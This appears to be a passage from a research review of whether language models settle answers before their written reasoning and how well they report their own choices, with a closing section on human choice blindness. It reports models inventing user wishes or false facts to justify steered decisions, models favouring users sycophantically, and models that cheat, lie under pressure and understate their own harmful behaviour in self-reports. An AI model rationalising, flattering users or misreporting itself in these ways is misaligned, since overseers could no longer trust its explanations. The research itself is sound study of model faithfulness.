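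On the easier questions, the probe and forced answering predicted the final answer well from the start, while the reader of the text caught up only later. On the harder ones, all three began near chance and improved gradually. Boppana and colleagues call the text "performative" when its reader lags behind the probe. They measured how much the probe and the reader differed in how fast their predictions improved as the text went on, with zero meaning they improved at the same rate. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on the easier questions and 0.012 on the harder ones. For GPT-OSS, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so the two predictions kept pace less well than for DeepSeek-R1, even on the harder questions.

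How easy a task is also depends on the model. In a small, 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, the probe started near chance on MMLU too and improved sharply only in the second half of the text.

"Performative" may be too strong for some of this deliberation. The reader could reply "N/A" if the text had not yet reached an answer, so the gap measures how late the answer appears in the text. On a question about the term "New World Order", the probe's confidence was already over 90% before DeepSeek-R1 wrote anything, but the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through the four options three times. A person who was fairly sure of the answer might also go through the options again to check it.

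Expressions of doubt carry some information. Boppana and colleagues counted the steps at which DeepSeek-R1 backtracked, reconsidered or had a sudden realisation. These moments were less frequent in the 215 of 522 responses where the probe stayed at least 90% confident throughout (0.020 per step) than in the others (0.045 per step). But they didn't reliably coincide with changes in the probe's prediction.

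The clearest evidence against an early decision comes from Mendi and Bent. They probed Qwen3-8B a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through its reasoning, and the AUC stayed between 0.64 and 0.68. It reached 0.976 at the end of the text. Their method can detect an early decision, because a probe at the end of the prompt scored 0.997 on a version of the model they had trained to output its decision without reasoning.

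The jump at the end is weaker evidence than it looks, because the text may have already stated the conclusion by then. The flat stretch before it could partly reflect a weak probe. Mendi and Bent's probes read one token at a time. Goodfire's *Reasoning Theater*, a summary of the work by Boppana and colleagues, reports that single-token probes on that task never exceeded 31.85% accuracy, where guessing gives 25%, while the pooled probe averaged 87.98%. Esakkiraja and colleagues also used single-token probes, and their scores dipped about 5% of the way into the text before recovering. The models may have become less certain at that point, or the information may have moved to tokens that the probes weren't reading.

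Mendi and Bent sampled only four positions in 196 cases. When they used whole conversations instead of three-line extracts, they found a modest early signal.

### What the probe picks up

As a baseline for their probe, Mendi and Bent trained a classifier on the words of the prompt alone, and its AUC was 0.631. The probe's AUC was only slightly higher, at 0.664, so it was probably detecting mostly the conversation rather than a decision about it. For the version trained to answer directly, the probe did far better than the word classifier (0.997 against 0.621), so the conversation alone can't explain that result.

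Activations before the written reasoning carry information about the conversation. Each of Mendi and Bent's examples called for one of five kinds of contribution, such as correcting a fact or defining a concept. A probe identified the kind 50.6% of the time before the reasoning and 33.5% of the time at the end. Guessing would give 20%, and probes trained on shuffled labels reached about 29%. The activations seem to encode the kind of situation first and the decision about how to respond later.

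The tool-calling result is more exposed to this problem. One of Esakkiraja and colleagues' two tests includes both simple requests that have a suitable tool and requests that none of the available tools can meet. A probe could score well on this test by detecting whether a tool matches the request, which is a fact about the prompt that the model may represent before deciding anything. A classifier that reads only the prompt would help show how much of the score this explains.

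A probe can also detect a disposition rather than a decision. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a note that an expert favours option B. Their probes, applied before the model wrote anything, predicted whether the hint would make it switch to that option about as well as another language model that read the whole chain of thought. Models switched more often on common-sense questions than on algebra. The probes may therefore detect the model's uncertainty about its answer, which would make it likely to follow the hint, rather than a decision to follow it.

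Once the text has begun, a probe for the final answer may instead be reading the option that the model is about to mention. If the agent is about to write "The right-hand door leads to the storeroom", its activations have to carry something that will produce the word "right", whichever door it eventually takes. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, tested this with logic puzzles that have several candidate answers. They picked the moment just before the model first named a wrong candidate, before it had named the right one, and trained one probe to predict the next candidate mentioned and another to predict the final answer. They compared the two with

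Δ = [Acc(M) − E(1/(K − 1))] − [Acc(F) − E(1/K)]

where M is the next mention, F is the final answer, K is the number of candidates in a puzzle and E is the average over puzzles. Each bracket is the probe's accuracy minus what guessing would give. Guessing is easier for M because the right answer is never the next mention at these positions.

For Qwen3.5-4B, the probe predicted the next mention correctly 96.6% of the time, against 23.4% for guessing, and the final answer 22.1% of the time, against 18.6% for guessing. Δ, the difference between these two margins over guessing, is about 0.70. For Llama-3.1-8B it was 0.575. Han and colleagues also measured how well a probe could predict the final answer as its first mention in the conclusion approached. Accuracy was 18.2% sixteen tokens before the mention, 39.3% four tokens before and 85.7% one token before. Someone who saw only the last figure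 could easily mistake the model starting to produce a word for the model making a decision.

These models wrote out their reasoning because the prompt asked them to. Han and colleagues then tried a small reasoning model derived from DeepSeek-R1 on lettered multiple-choice questions. Just before the model mentioned an option it would not choose, the probe predicted that option 79.4% of the time and the model's final answer 30.3% of the time. This resembles the earlier result, but a control probe trained on shuffled labels scored 42.6% when it should have scored about 33%. Models tend to discuss options in order, so some letters are more likely than others to come next, and a probe can benefit from this without using any information from the activations. Treating 42.6% as the baseline would still leave a Δ of 0.332, but because the control failed, Han and colleagues' own rules keep them from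 counting the result as evidence.

In a later test, the final answer was easier to predict, relative to baseline, than the next option mentioned, which reversed the earlier result. Qwen3-8B answered multiple-choice questions, and a pooled probe like the one in *Reasoning Theater* beat its baseline by 62.8 percentage points for the final answer and by 23.0 for the next mention. Even before the text had referred to any option, the probe for the final answer was 40.2 points above its baseline. On the 102 questions the model got wrong, this probe output the model's wrong answer 79.8% of the time and the correct one 11.5% of the time, so it wasn't just solving the questions.

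On this kind of question, a pooled probe does seem to detect the answer the model is going to give. Han and colleagues can't say why the puzzles gave the opposite result, because the model, the task and the probe all changed. Their objection also applies less to probes used before the chain of thought begins, since a chain of thought rarely opens by naming an option.

### Steering the early state

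To test whether the early state causes the choice, Esakkiraja and colleagues built a steering vector from the activations before tool calls and before other replies. They tried it on 100 new cases in each direction. The table shows how often the strongest steering reversed the decision.

| Model and test | Steered away from calling a tool | Steered towards calling one |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49% | 62% |
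| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58% | 79% |

The paper's abstract gives the range as 7% to 79%. A vector of similar size from an unrelated true-or-false task never changed the decision.

When steering changed the decision, the chain of thought often justified the new one. Asked to play the song "Baby Shark" with no tool except a volume control, Qwen3-4B normally explained that it couldn't play music. With steering, it noted the same problem, then reasoned that the correct action was to set the volume to 100. Two language models classified such changes in reasoning, and their classifications agreed for 58 cases in which steering made Qwen3-4B call a tool on When2Call. In 53 of these, it had invented facts or wishes that the user never expressed.

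Rationalising was less common when the steering discouraged tool calls. In the largest group of GLM-Z1-9B's reversals on BFCL, the text went back and forth between the two actions. Qwen3-4B, asked to find a unisex salon in Pleasanton, considered at length whether it also needed the state, then asked the user for more details. Here the text reads more like the way the model reached its decision than like a justification for one it had already made.

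Cox and colleagues steered their five models along the probe's direction and compared the effect with that of random vectors of the same length. The probe's direction changed more answers in every case, although strong random vectors changed up to about half of them, as expected if a model were just guessing between two options. When steered to call a sentence about Lionel Messi plausible, one model wrote that Messi is a basketball player. Cox and colleagues argue that inventing a premise to fit the conclusion requires intact reasoning. But in a random sample of 200 steered answers, the model that judged them classified 108 as having false premises and a conclusion that didn't follow from them, and only 47 as having false premises that supported the conclusion.

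A larger weakness of both experiments is that the researchers computed the vector from activations before the text but kept adding it while the model wrote its reasoning and answer. The steering could therefore have worked by changing the reasoning text, or by directly making one answer token more likely when the model answered. Qwen3-4B's results give some reason to suspect that it worked by changing the text. Steering the model towards a tool call on When2Call changed 62% of decisions when it reasoned and only 29% when it didn't. If the state before the text fixed the choice by itself, removing the text shouldn't have weakened the steering so much.

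Cox and colleagues also tested a reasoning model, GPT-OSS 20B. On the anachronism questions, the probe's AUC was above 0.9, yet steering along its direction changed hardly any more answers than steering with random vectors. They suggest that reasoning models' answers depend more on the text. But the early state may have mattered, and this vector may have been a poor way to change it.

Han and colleagues tried to steer the final answer themselves, but their intervention failed a basic check. It should have changed the answer when applied at the position where the model writes it, yet it did so in none of 400 cases, so they draw no conclusion from it. In an exploratory test, they replaced the whole activation vector before one mention with the vector from before another. The next mention changed to match in 70% of cases, while the final answer changed in 0.5%, compared with 0.3% without the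 intervention. An intervention can therefore often change what a model mentions next with almost no visible effect on its conclusion.

### Whether the text can still change the choice

Cox and colleagues replaced the chain of thought with three dots and asked the models for the answer. In 18 of 20 combinations of model and task, at most 20% of the answers changed. Both exceptions were on the sports questions, where Gemma 2 9B changed 52% of its answers and Qwen 2.5 1.5B changed 32%.

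This shows that the models could usually answer without the text, but not that they had an answer before it. On logical deduction, Qwen 2.5 3B changed none of its answers, although the probe's AUC there was only 0.690. The network may have worked out the answer only when it had to give one. Forced answering has the same limitation, because demanding an answer may produce the decision it is supposed to reveal.

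When Cox and colleagues inserted misleading reasoning instead of dots, many more answers changed. The effect was largest on the anachronism questions, where between 52% and 78% of answers changed, even though the probe was almost perfect on that task. So an answer that a probe can predict with near certainty may still be easy to overturn. However, another model had written the misleading text. People who have made a decision can also change their minds when they hear something false, and that doesn't mean they hadn't decided. It matters more whether the text that a model writes for itself would change its choice.

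The decision sometimes seems to come before the written deliberation. Esakkiraja and colleagues found that the probe's prediction before the text matched its prediction at the end a little over 80% of the time. In the remaining cases, either the model changed course or the early prediction was wrong. DeepSeek-R1 changed course more clearly on a question about Python. The probe's confidence in option B rose to 90%, but at step 38 the model identified the question as being about Python 3 and switched to C.

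On most easy questions, though, the later text makes little difference. Goodfire stopped DeepSeek-R1 as soon as the probe was 95% confident and used the probe's prediction as the answer. It reports that this cut token use on MMLU by 67.7% while keeping 96.7% of the original accuracy. On the harder questions, token use fell by 33.4% with no loss of accuracy.

When choosing between speaking and staying silent, Qwen3-8B spoke up at 98.9% of the moments when it should have stayed silent if it had no chain of thought, compared with 23.2% when it reasoned. This difference may come only from the model being in its reasoning mode, regardless of what it writes there. To test this, Mendi and Bent cut the reasoning off partway and compared this with neutral filler of the same length. The filler changed more decisions than the cut did. Keeping the first half of the real text moved decisions back towards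 those the model made with the full text, so the content had a modest effect. The probe couldn't yet detect a decision at the halfway point, which suggests that the text was affecting the choice before the choice had formed.

### Locating commitment by resampling

Resampling tests the model's own chain of thought, without a probe or inserted text that the model didn't write. Researchers generate many continuations from the end of each sentence, and the distribution of outcomes at each point shows where the choice stops varying.

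Suppose the agent at the junction writes six sentences and is restarted 100 times after each one. It goes left in 70, 74, 61, 97, 98 and 99 of those restarts, respectively. With a cut-off of 95%, it commits at the fourth sentence, which might be "The food is in the kitchen". If the share had fallen to 80% after the fifth, the commitment would come later, because the share has to stay above the cut-off. If the true share is 70%, the standard error with 100 restarts is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 100), or about 4.6 percentage points, so the rise from 70 to 74 may be chance.

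Even this short example takes 600 restarts, and Boppana and colleagues think a thorough analysis like this would take too much compute for models as large as theirs. Approximations take less compute. For example, Han and colleagues describe work by Daniel Scalena and others, who estimate the importance of each step from the model's scores for the possible answers. They find a sharp boundary after which the answer is settled, and they can detect this boundary from the activations.

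Late commitment is fairly good evidence against an early decision. If a third of the restarts after the third sentence still go right, neither the map nor the first three sentences had determined the choice. Early commitment is harder to interpret, because a choice can be predictable before the agent has made it.

Qwen3.5-4B solved 98.7% of the logic puzzles when it wrote out its reasoning, so restarts from before its first sentence would nearly always end in the same answer. By the definition of commitment, it had committed before writing anything. Yet a probe at that point predicted the answer only 17.8% of the time, which is about chance. Llama-3.1-8B also scored at chance when it had to answer such puzzles immediately, but 51.1% when it could write first. At least for Llama, the model seems to rely on the text to reach its answer. Researchers who find early commitment should therefore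 also test whether the model makes the same choice when the text is replaced with filler.

### How far the studies support an early decision

The table sets the results against the steps of the inference. A dash means that the study offers little evidence on that step.

| Study | A probe predicts the choice before the text | The activations encode the choice itself | The early state causes the choice | The text is unlikely to change it |
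|---|---|---|---|---|
| Esakkiraja and colleagues | Supports | Unclear: the prompt may explain the score | Some support, but steering continued during the text | Mixed: early and late predictions agree in just over 80% of cases |
| Cox and colleagues | Supports, least for deduction | Some support from steering | Some support, with the same problem; no clear effect in the reasoning model | Supports when dots replace the text; weakens when the text misleads |
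| Boppana and colleagues | Supports for easy questions, weakens for hard ones | – | – | Supports for easy questions, weakens for hard ones |
| Mendi and Bent | Weakens | Weakens: the prompt's words predict almost as well | – | Weakens: the content has a modest effect |
| Mirtaheri and Belkin | Supports, for switching to a hinted answer | Unclear: the probe may detect uncertainty | – | – |
| Han and colleagues | – | Weakens for puzzles, supports for multiple choice | – | – |

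No study establishes every step of the inference for one model and one task. Cox and colleagues come closest with the anachronism questions. On these, the probe is nearly perfect, steering works, and removing the text changes at most 14% of the answers. Those models probably have a strong leaning before they write. For hard questions, and for the decision whether to speak, the inference fails at the first step.

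To test the causal step more cleanly, a researcher could steer the activations only at the end of the prompt, not while the model writes, and count how many choices change. Comparing that number with and without the chain of thought would show how much of the effect passes through the text.

### The same inference about people

In 1983 the neuroscientist Benjamin Libet and colleagues published an experiment in which people moved a hand whenever they felt like it and used a fast clock to report when they first felt the urge. On average they reported feeling it about 0.2 seconds before the movement, but a slow build-up of electrical activity in the brain, called the readiness potential, began about half a second before it. Many people concluded that the brain decides before the person does, which assumes that the early signal encodes the decision and that nothing afterwards could change it.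 In 2019 Uri Maoz and colleagues had people choose between two charities. In some rounds the choice determined which charity would get $1,000, and in others both would get the same amount regardless. The readiness potential appeared before the arbitrary choices and was absent, or nearly so, before the ones that mattered. People may still settle deliberate choices before they are aware of doing so, but the readiness potential gives little reason to think so, because Libet's participants had nothing to deliberate about.

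## Reports of what else the model might have done

After the agent goes left, researchers could also ask which doors it might have taken, how likely each was, and where it would have gone if the map had been different. It might answer, "I had a 70% chance of going left and a 30% chance of going right, and I'd have gone right if the food had been in the storeroom." Researchers can test every part of that answer without looking inside the network.

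### Coherence and accuracy

A report is coherent if its parts are consistent and it stays the same when nothing relevant has changed. If the options exclude each other and cover every case, the probabilities the model reports for them must sum to one. This tests coherence only if the researcher asks for each probability separately, because asking for two numbers that add up to one nearly guarantees the result.

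What the agent says about changed circumstances must also fit its overall odds. Suppose it hasn't seen the map yet and thinks the food is equally likely to be on either side. It says that it would go left 95% of the time if the food were on the left and 5% of the time if it were on the right. Its overall chance of going left is then

0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.5

so an agent that also gives itself an 80% chance of going left contradicts itself.

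The odds should stay the same if the researcher rewords the question or lists the right-hand door first. They should also stay the same in a fresh context, where the agent can't copy its earlier answer. The new context has to include the same map, though, since a different map can change the agent's policy.

A report is accurate if its odds match how often the agent takes each option when researchers rerun it. One measure of the error is the total variation distance,

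D = ½ Σ |p(i) − q(i)|

where p holds the stated odds and q the frequencies. It is 0 for a perfect match and 1 for odds that put everything on options the agent never takes.

Researchers can also check calibration across many junctions by testing whether the agent goes left 70% of the time at the junctions where it gave left a 70% chance. Calibration isn't enough by itself, because an agent can be perfectly calibrated even if its reports don't distinguish one junction from another. For example, it might always go left at one junction and always go right at another, but report a 50% chance of left at both. The correlation between stated probabilities and actual frequencies detects this failure, but it would still be perfect if every stated probability were 20 points too low.

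### A coherent report that is wrong

Suppose there is equally good food behind both doors, and the prompt tells the agent to pick one at random. The agent says that it has a 50% chance of taking each door. It gives the same odds when the researcher rewords the question, reverses the doors or starts a new conversation, so the report passes every test of coherence. The researcher then restarts the agent 200 times, and it goes left 195 times. The distance is

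½ (|0.5 − 0.975| + |0.5 − 0.025|) = 0.475

With 200 restarts and a true chance of 50%, the standard error would be only 3.5 percentage points, so bad luck can't explain the difference.

*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that GPT-4o's answers over 200 separate calls were at a distance of 0.475 from a fair coin. The distance was 0.020 when the model stated the probabilities and an outside program made the draws, and 0.045 when the model wrote lists of 20 flips in one reply, where it could take its earlier flips into account.

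In that experiment, GPT-4o was describing a fair coin, not predicting its own flips. But a model that used what it had learned about coins to answer questions about itself would make this mistake.

### What "what would you have said?" means

At temperature zero, researchers can find out what a model would have said to a different prompt by running it on that prompt. At higher temperatures, the output also depends on random sampling, and it is less clear whether the new run should use the same random draws as the original.

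Suppose an agent goes right with probability 0.3 when it sees map A and 0.6 when it sees map B. It saw map A and went right. Where would it have gone with map B? The table shows two programs that could implement this policy, each using a random number from 1 to 10.

| Random number | Program 1, map A | Program 1, map B | Program 2, map A | Program 2, map B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | right | left | right | right |
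| 4–6 | left | right | left | right |
| 7–9 | left | right | left | left |
| 10 | left | left | left | left |

Since the agent went right, its number was 1, 2 or 3. If we hold that number fixed, the agent would certainly have gone left under program 1 and right under program 2. The two programs have the same policy, so we can't tell from the policy alone what the agent would have done.

Beckers (2025), in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, uses a similar example and argues that the number shouldn't carry over. Beckers treats each draw as truly random and defends what he calls the simple semantics:

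P\*(Y\* = y\* | Y = y, X = x, X\* = x\*) = P(Y = y\* | X = x\*)

Here x and y are the actual prompt and output, x\* is a different prompt, and y\* is a possible output for it. The formula means that the actual run doesn't affect how likely y\* would have been. With map B, the agent would have had a 60% chance of going right, whatever it did with map A. This is because each token depends on all the text before it. If the prompt changes, every later token is drawn in a situation that never arose in the actual run, so the actual draws provide no information about it.

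Beckers admits that a deterministic program generates the random numbers. But if that program used the current time as its starting point, "What if the prompt had been different?" could have a different answer from "What if the prompt had been different and it had been Wednesday?", even though few people who ask the first question care about the day.

Chatzi and colleagues and Ravfogel and colleagues do carry over the randomness of the original draw, using a sampling method that favours outputs close to the actual one. Suppose an agent had a 3% chance of going right and did so, and that removing a comma from the prompt wouldn't have changed the odds. The simple semantics gives a 97% chance that the agent would have gone left without the comma. Under the closeness condition, it would still have gone right, which seems more intuitive because removing the comma looks irrelevant. Beckers replies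 that researchers can add this condition to the simple semantics when it suits their purpose. It is unhelpful when they want to know which changes to the prompt would have changed the answer, because it makes such changes harder to find.

The simple semantics applies only when the prompt is different. If the prompt stays the same, the actual output has a probability of 1 on Beckers's account. So when an agent that went left says, "There was a 30% chance I'd go right," the charitable reading is that it means the chance before its output was sampled. Researchers can estimate that chance by resampling the original prompt. They can also change the prompt and resample to estimate what the agent would have done in the changed circumstances.

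### Naming the possible answers

A model has to name its options before it can give odds for them. Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues (2025), in *Self-reflective Uncertainties*, tested whether a model can summarise the answers it might give to a question. A good summary might be "I'm 75% sure that it's Paris, but it could also be Toulouse or Marseille", if the model gives those answers when researchers resample it.

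To score a summary, the researchers sample 50 answers from the model. They then take further answers, hide one word at a time, and have a second model guess the hidden word, first with the summary in its prompt and then with the 50 answers instead. If the summary contains the same information as the answers, the second model's guesses should be the same in both cases. In a test on 1,000 questions, 94.2% of the time this method scored a complete summary higher than one that left out some possibilities, compared with 47.9% for a language model asked to rate the summaries.

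Even reasoning models were poor at summarising the range of answers they might give. Models could produce faithful summaries if they first sampled several answers and then summarised those, so the difficulty seems to lie in finding out what the possible answers are rather than in describing them.

### Predicting a decision in a dilemma

Naphade and colleagues tested whether models can predict where their own reasoning will lead. They generated 750 ethical dilemmas, each with two possible actions, and kept the 196 on which three other models disagreed most. Each model then answered under three conditions:

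1. It reasoned step by step and stated its odds of taking each action. The researchers averaged these over ten runs.
2. It predicted, without writing any reasoning, the odds that its "future self" would state after reasoning.
3. It stated its odds immediately, without reasoning or predicting anything.

If a model's prediction is closer to its odds after reasoning than its immediate answer is, the model has done more than repeat its first reaction. GPT-5.2's predictions were much closer by Kullback–Leibler divergence. Across this and other tasks, such as predicting a particular word of their own answer, models tended to predict themselves better than other models predicted them (p = 0.021).

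The main weakness is that the researchers never counted the model's choices in the dilemmas. A model might give a 60% chance of action A after every run of reasoning, yet take A every time if it had to act. A prediction of 60% would then match the model's stated probability but not its behavior. The prompts also required the two numbers to sum to one, so the experiment provides little evidence about coherence.

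The advantage over other models may also come simply from similarity. Lindsey reviews earlier work in which models predicted similar models better than dissimilar ones, and every model is most similar to itself. He accepts that models have an advantage in predicting themselves because they share their own learned concepts, but doesn't think this shows that they are explicitly aware of their own processing.

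### Self-reports compared with measured behaviour

In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) measured models' behaviour with nine tests, including whether a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects, cheats on a task or lies under pressure. Each test has many conditions. For example, the first measures how often the model gives in for each of many school and university subjects. Blandfort and Pawar asked twelve models (counting versions with and without reasoning separately) to predict these rates, then correlated the predictions with the measured rates.

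They also asked the same questions about "capable AI agents in general". If a model has information specific to itself, its answers about itself should predict its behaviour better than its answers about AI agents in general do. The table gives the average correlations.

| Information provided | The model's answers about itself | Its answers about AI agents in general | Predictions from other models |
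|---|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.10 (about themselves) |
| The model's record in other conditions | 0.19 | – | 0.28 (an outside model reading the same record) |
| The exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.35 (about themselves) |

The models' answers were more accurate when they had more information. But even when the models saw the exact questions, their answers about themselves correlated only slightly better with their own behaviour (0.27) than with other models' behaviour (0.25). The average of other models' behaviour was a better predictor, with a correlation of 0.53.

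The 0.35 for other models is a somewhat unfair comparison because it averages several models' answers, which removes noise. The comparison with AI agents in general doesn't have this problem, since a single model answers both questions. Each model also has to differ from the others to have anything particular to itself to report. On a test of academic ability, the models found nearly the same subjects difficult, so only about 4% of the variation was specific to a model. On tests where an agent had to follow a company's policies, the model-specific share was far larger, but the models' predictions were still weak. They had seen only the opening of each conversation, which makes a long interaction hard to predict.

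Asking models about themselves, rather than about AI agents in general, did lower their estimated rates of harmful behaviour, by 15 percentage points when they had only a description and by 9 points when they saw the exact questions. The three most capable models in the study didn't report on themselves significantly better than the smaller ones, though the uncertainty allows for a small improvement.

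There is some evidence that the answers contain information specific to the model. After the researchers accounted for the average behaviour of other models, answers based on the exact questions still correlated with the model's own behaviour at 0.12. This could reflect a better reading of the questions rather than self-knowledge. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports a clearer advantage when models explain their own answers. These explanations helped others predict a model's behaviour more than explanations by other models did, even when those models were stronger. Explaining a particular answer may be easier than estimating a rate across many situations.

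Blandfort and Pawar also trained four models, each on records of its own behaviour. The models got better at predicting the kind of behaviour in the records, but the training changed that behaviour too, so each model was partly describing how it had behaved before the training.

### What the model would have decided without a fact

In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) asked models what they would have decided if they hadn't known a person's race or gender. They adapted 65 yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to approve a loan, from a dataset by Alex Tamkin and colleagues, and made eight versions of each by varying the person's race and gender. Running the model on a ninth version, which left out both, shows what it would have decided without knowing either, as the simple semantics requires.

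The researchers measured each response as the score for "yes" minus the score for "no" and calculated how far it was on average from the response to the ninth version.

| Condition | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| No special instruction | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| "Ignore" race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| "If you didn't know" them | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| Answer only a version without them, placed later in the same conversation | 3.81 | 7.25 |

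Asking what the model would have decided therefore gave a worse estimate than using its ordinary answer. For Qwen, the average error rose from 1.34 to 5.46. An error of 1.34 changes the odds of "yes" by a factor of about 4, and an error of 5.46 by a factor of about 235.

These errors don't always change the decision. If the score difference rises from 5 to 10, the probability of "yes" rises only from 99.3% to 99.995%. But the instruction also made both models more likely to say "yes" in cases where they would have said "no" without the information. The models had to answer in one word, so the results don't show how well a model could do after reasoning. The instructions reduced some differences between racial and gender groups, so a decision can become less biased while becoming a worse estimate of what the model would have decided.

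Christian and Mazor then gave the models a tool that sends a prompt to a fresh copy of the same model. When asked what it would have decided without the information, GPT-4.1 used the tool 35% of the time and Qwen 8%. GPT-4.1 never stated the person's race or gender in its prompts, though it sometimes revealed the gender with a pronoun. When the researchers supplied the copy's answer to a correctly edited prompt, both models usually adopted it, and their responses were closer to the true ones than in any other condition.

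The models sometimes gave a different answer from the copy's, even though the copy's was the right answer to "What would I have said?" In a second experiment, they had to take sides in a dispute between the user and someone else, and the copy didn't know which side was the user's. GPT-4.1 followed the copy 83% of the time when the copy favoured the user and 76% when it didn't. Christian and Mazor think that the models sometimes knowingly favour the user. The difference could also arise because the prompt biases the model towards the user's side even when it has the copy's answer.

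### What the model would have decided with more information

Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim (2026) tested the opposite change in *I Don't Miss You, but I Do*. They withheld one of two inputs from ten models that handle text and images, then asked each model what it would answer if it had both. In one task, the model had to name a film's genres from its plot summary, its poster or both. The researchers then supplied the missing input and compared the answers.

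In 78 of the 80 combinations of model, task and missing input, the models' answers changed more often than the models had predicted. The median predicted rate of change was at most 9.6% on every task, but the median actual rate was 70.1% on the film task. In two other tasks, the text and the image contained the same information, so an ideal reasoner would give the same answer with either one missing. The models almost always predicted that their answers wouldn't change on these tasks, but the median rate of change on one of them was 34.4%. They may have been predicting what they ought to do rather than what they would do.

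The film result is weaker evidence against the models than it seems. A model might predict that its answer will probably change without being able to predict the new answer. With dozens of possible genre combinations, its current answer may still be its best guess. But the models also had to report whether their input was sufficient, and they rarely reported that it was insufficient when their answers later changed.

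These predictions also depend on the wording of the question. The original prompt included a remark that it was normal for the models to repeat their current answer if the missing input would add nothing. Without that remark, the median predicted rate of change in the film task rose from 10.3% to 32.0% for the two models tested. The predicted rates were still too low in 52 of 64 combinations with alternative wordings.

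Models can learn to answer some of these questions better. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, edited real prompts and sampled 30 responses to each version. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misread what a piece of code did in 26 of 30 responses. When the researchers renamed "max" and "min" in the code to "a" and "b", it made the mistake in only 1 of 30. They also trained models to predict whether such edits would change their own behaviour, and the models' predictions improved even on prompts from a source not used in training.

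### Silent simulation

A correct answer to "Which door would you take?" may come from self-simulation, in which the agent silently makes the choice and reports the result. Naphade and colleagues tried to rule this out by telling the models not to write any reasoning. But that instruction prevents only written simulation, since a network can do a lot of the same work before it produces its first token.

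One of their own experiments suggests that something like this happens. Asking Qwen3-32B to predict its decision made its attention spread more widely over the dilemma at one layer. When the researchers copied this attention pattern into a run where the model answered immediately, it accounted for 23.9% of the difference between the two answers. They suspect that the wider attention leads to a more careful analysis of the dilemma, as written reasoning would. If so, the model predicts its decision partly by analyzing the dilemma more carefully, not by consulting information about itself.

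If an agent predicts "I would go left" by simulating the choice, the prediction is still true as long as the agent would go left. The report can also depend on the agent's actual policy, because training that changed where the agent goes would probably change the simulation too. Simulation does matter to the separate question of whether the report counts as introspection. It also matters if the agent claims to remember how it made an earlier choice, because a simulation run afterwards might reach the same choice by a different process.

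Simulation also explains some of the failures. If an agent goes left 70% of the time, simulating one choice gives it "left" or "right" but not the 70%. Christian and Mazor found that an agent can't easily simulate how it would decide without a fact that is still in its prompt. It also can't work out a rate across hundreds of situations by simulating one of them. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that no single run of the network represents such a rate, which may be why training a model to predict individual answers didn't help it predict its general tendencies.

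A model that can call a copy of itself avoids most of these problems. It can remove the fact from the prompt, run the copy 100 times and report the frequency of each outcome, with a standard error of at most five percentage points. Its report would then be about as accurate as a researcher's, because both would be based on observed frequencies.

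## Reports of why and how a choice was made

When someone asks the agent at the junction why it went left, it might write, "Because of the food." This could be true even if the agent has no access to how it chose. Anyone who saw the map and watched it go left would probably give the same reason. Psychologists have the same problem with people's explanations, and several current tests of language models resemble their experiments.

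### What people know about their own choices

In 1977, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often have no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements. When people explain what they did, they may rely instead on the situation and on general beliefs about how people decide. In one experiment, shoppers chose among four identical pairs of stockings in a row. They tended to choose the pair on the far right, but nearly all denied that its position had affected their choice.

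Some of the shoppers who denied that position affected their choice may have been right. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) describes Smith and Miller's 1978 objection that an effect measured across a group can't show what any one member could report. Suppose 40% of shoppers took the right-hand pair, when 25% would have done so by chance. Position then made the difference for about 15 of every 40 who took it, and the other 25 would have taken it anyway.

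Choice blindness experiments avoid this problem because the researchers know what each person chose. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed people pairs of faces and asked which was more attractive. On some trials, the experimenter secretly swapped the faces, gave the participant the rejected one and asked why they had chosen it. Participants pointed out the swap on only 13% of these trials, and many gave reasons for choosing a face they had rejected. In *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2006) explain that they developed the method because nobody was continuing Nisbett and Wilson's widely cited experimental work.

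The detection rate depends on who takes part and what they choose between. In *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, a computerised version run in Singapore, participants reported 16.9% of swaps immediately. In *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, about 10% of adolescents reported a swap immediately, compared with 51% to 63% of children choosing between toys.

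People may also notice a swap without mentioning it. In the Singapore experiment, 12 of the 32 participants mentioned at least one swap when it happened, and another 12 described one afterwards when the researchers asked about problems with the task. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, 2025) found that people's pupils widened on swapped trials whether or not they reported the swap, and that participants had noticed more swaps than they reported at the time. Johansson had told the British Psychological Society's research digest that interviews after the original experiment ruled out participants being afraid to speak up. None of this evidence is conclusive. Pupils widen with surprise even when a person doesn't know what has changed, and people who have just learned about a trick have a motive to claim they saw through it.

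Even if many participants noticed the swap, they could still give reasons for a choice they hadn't made. Šekrst and Geld report that a later analysis found few systematic differences in wording between explanations of real and swapped choices. A fluent explanation is therefore poor evidence that someone has access to their reasons. In *People confabulate with high confidence* (2021), Rebouillat and colleagues found that misleading feedback affected people's reports most when they had weak internal evidence for their decision, and that they could be very confident in a wrong report.

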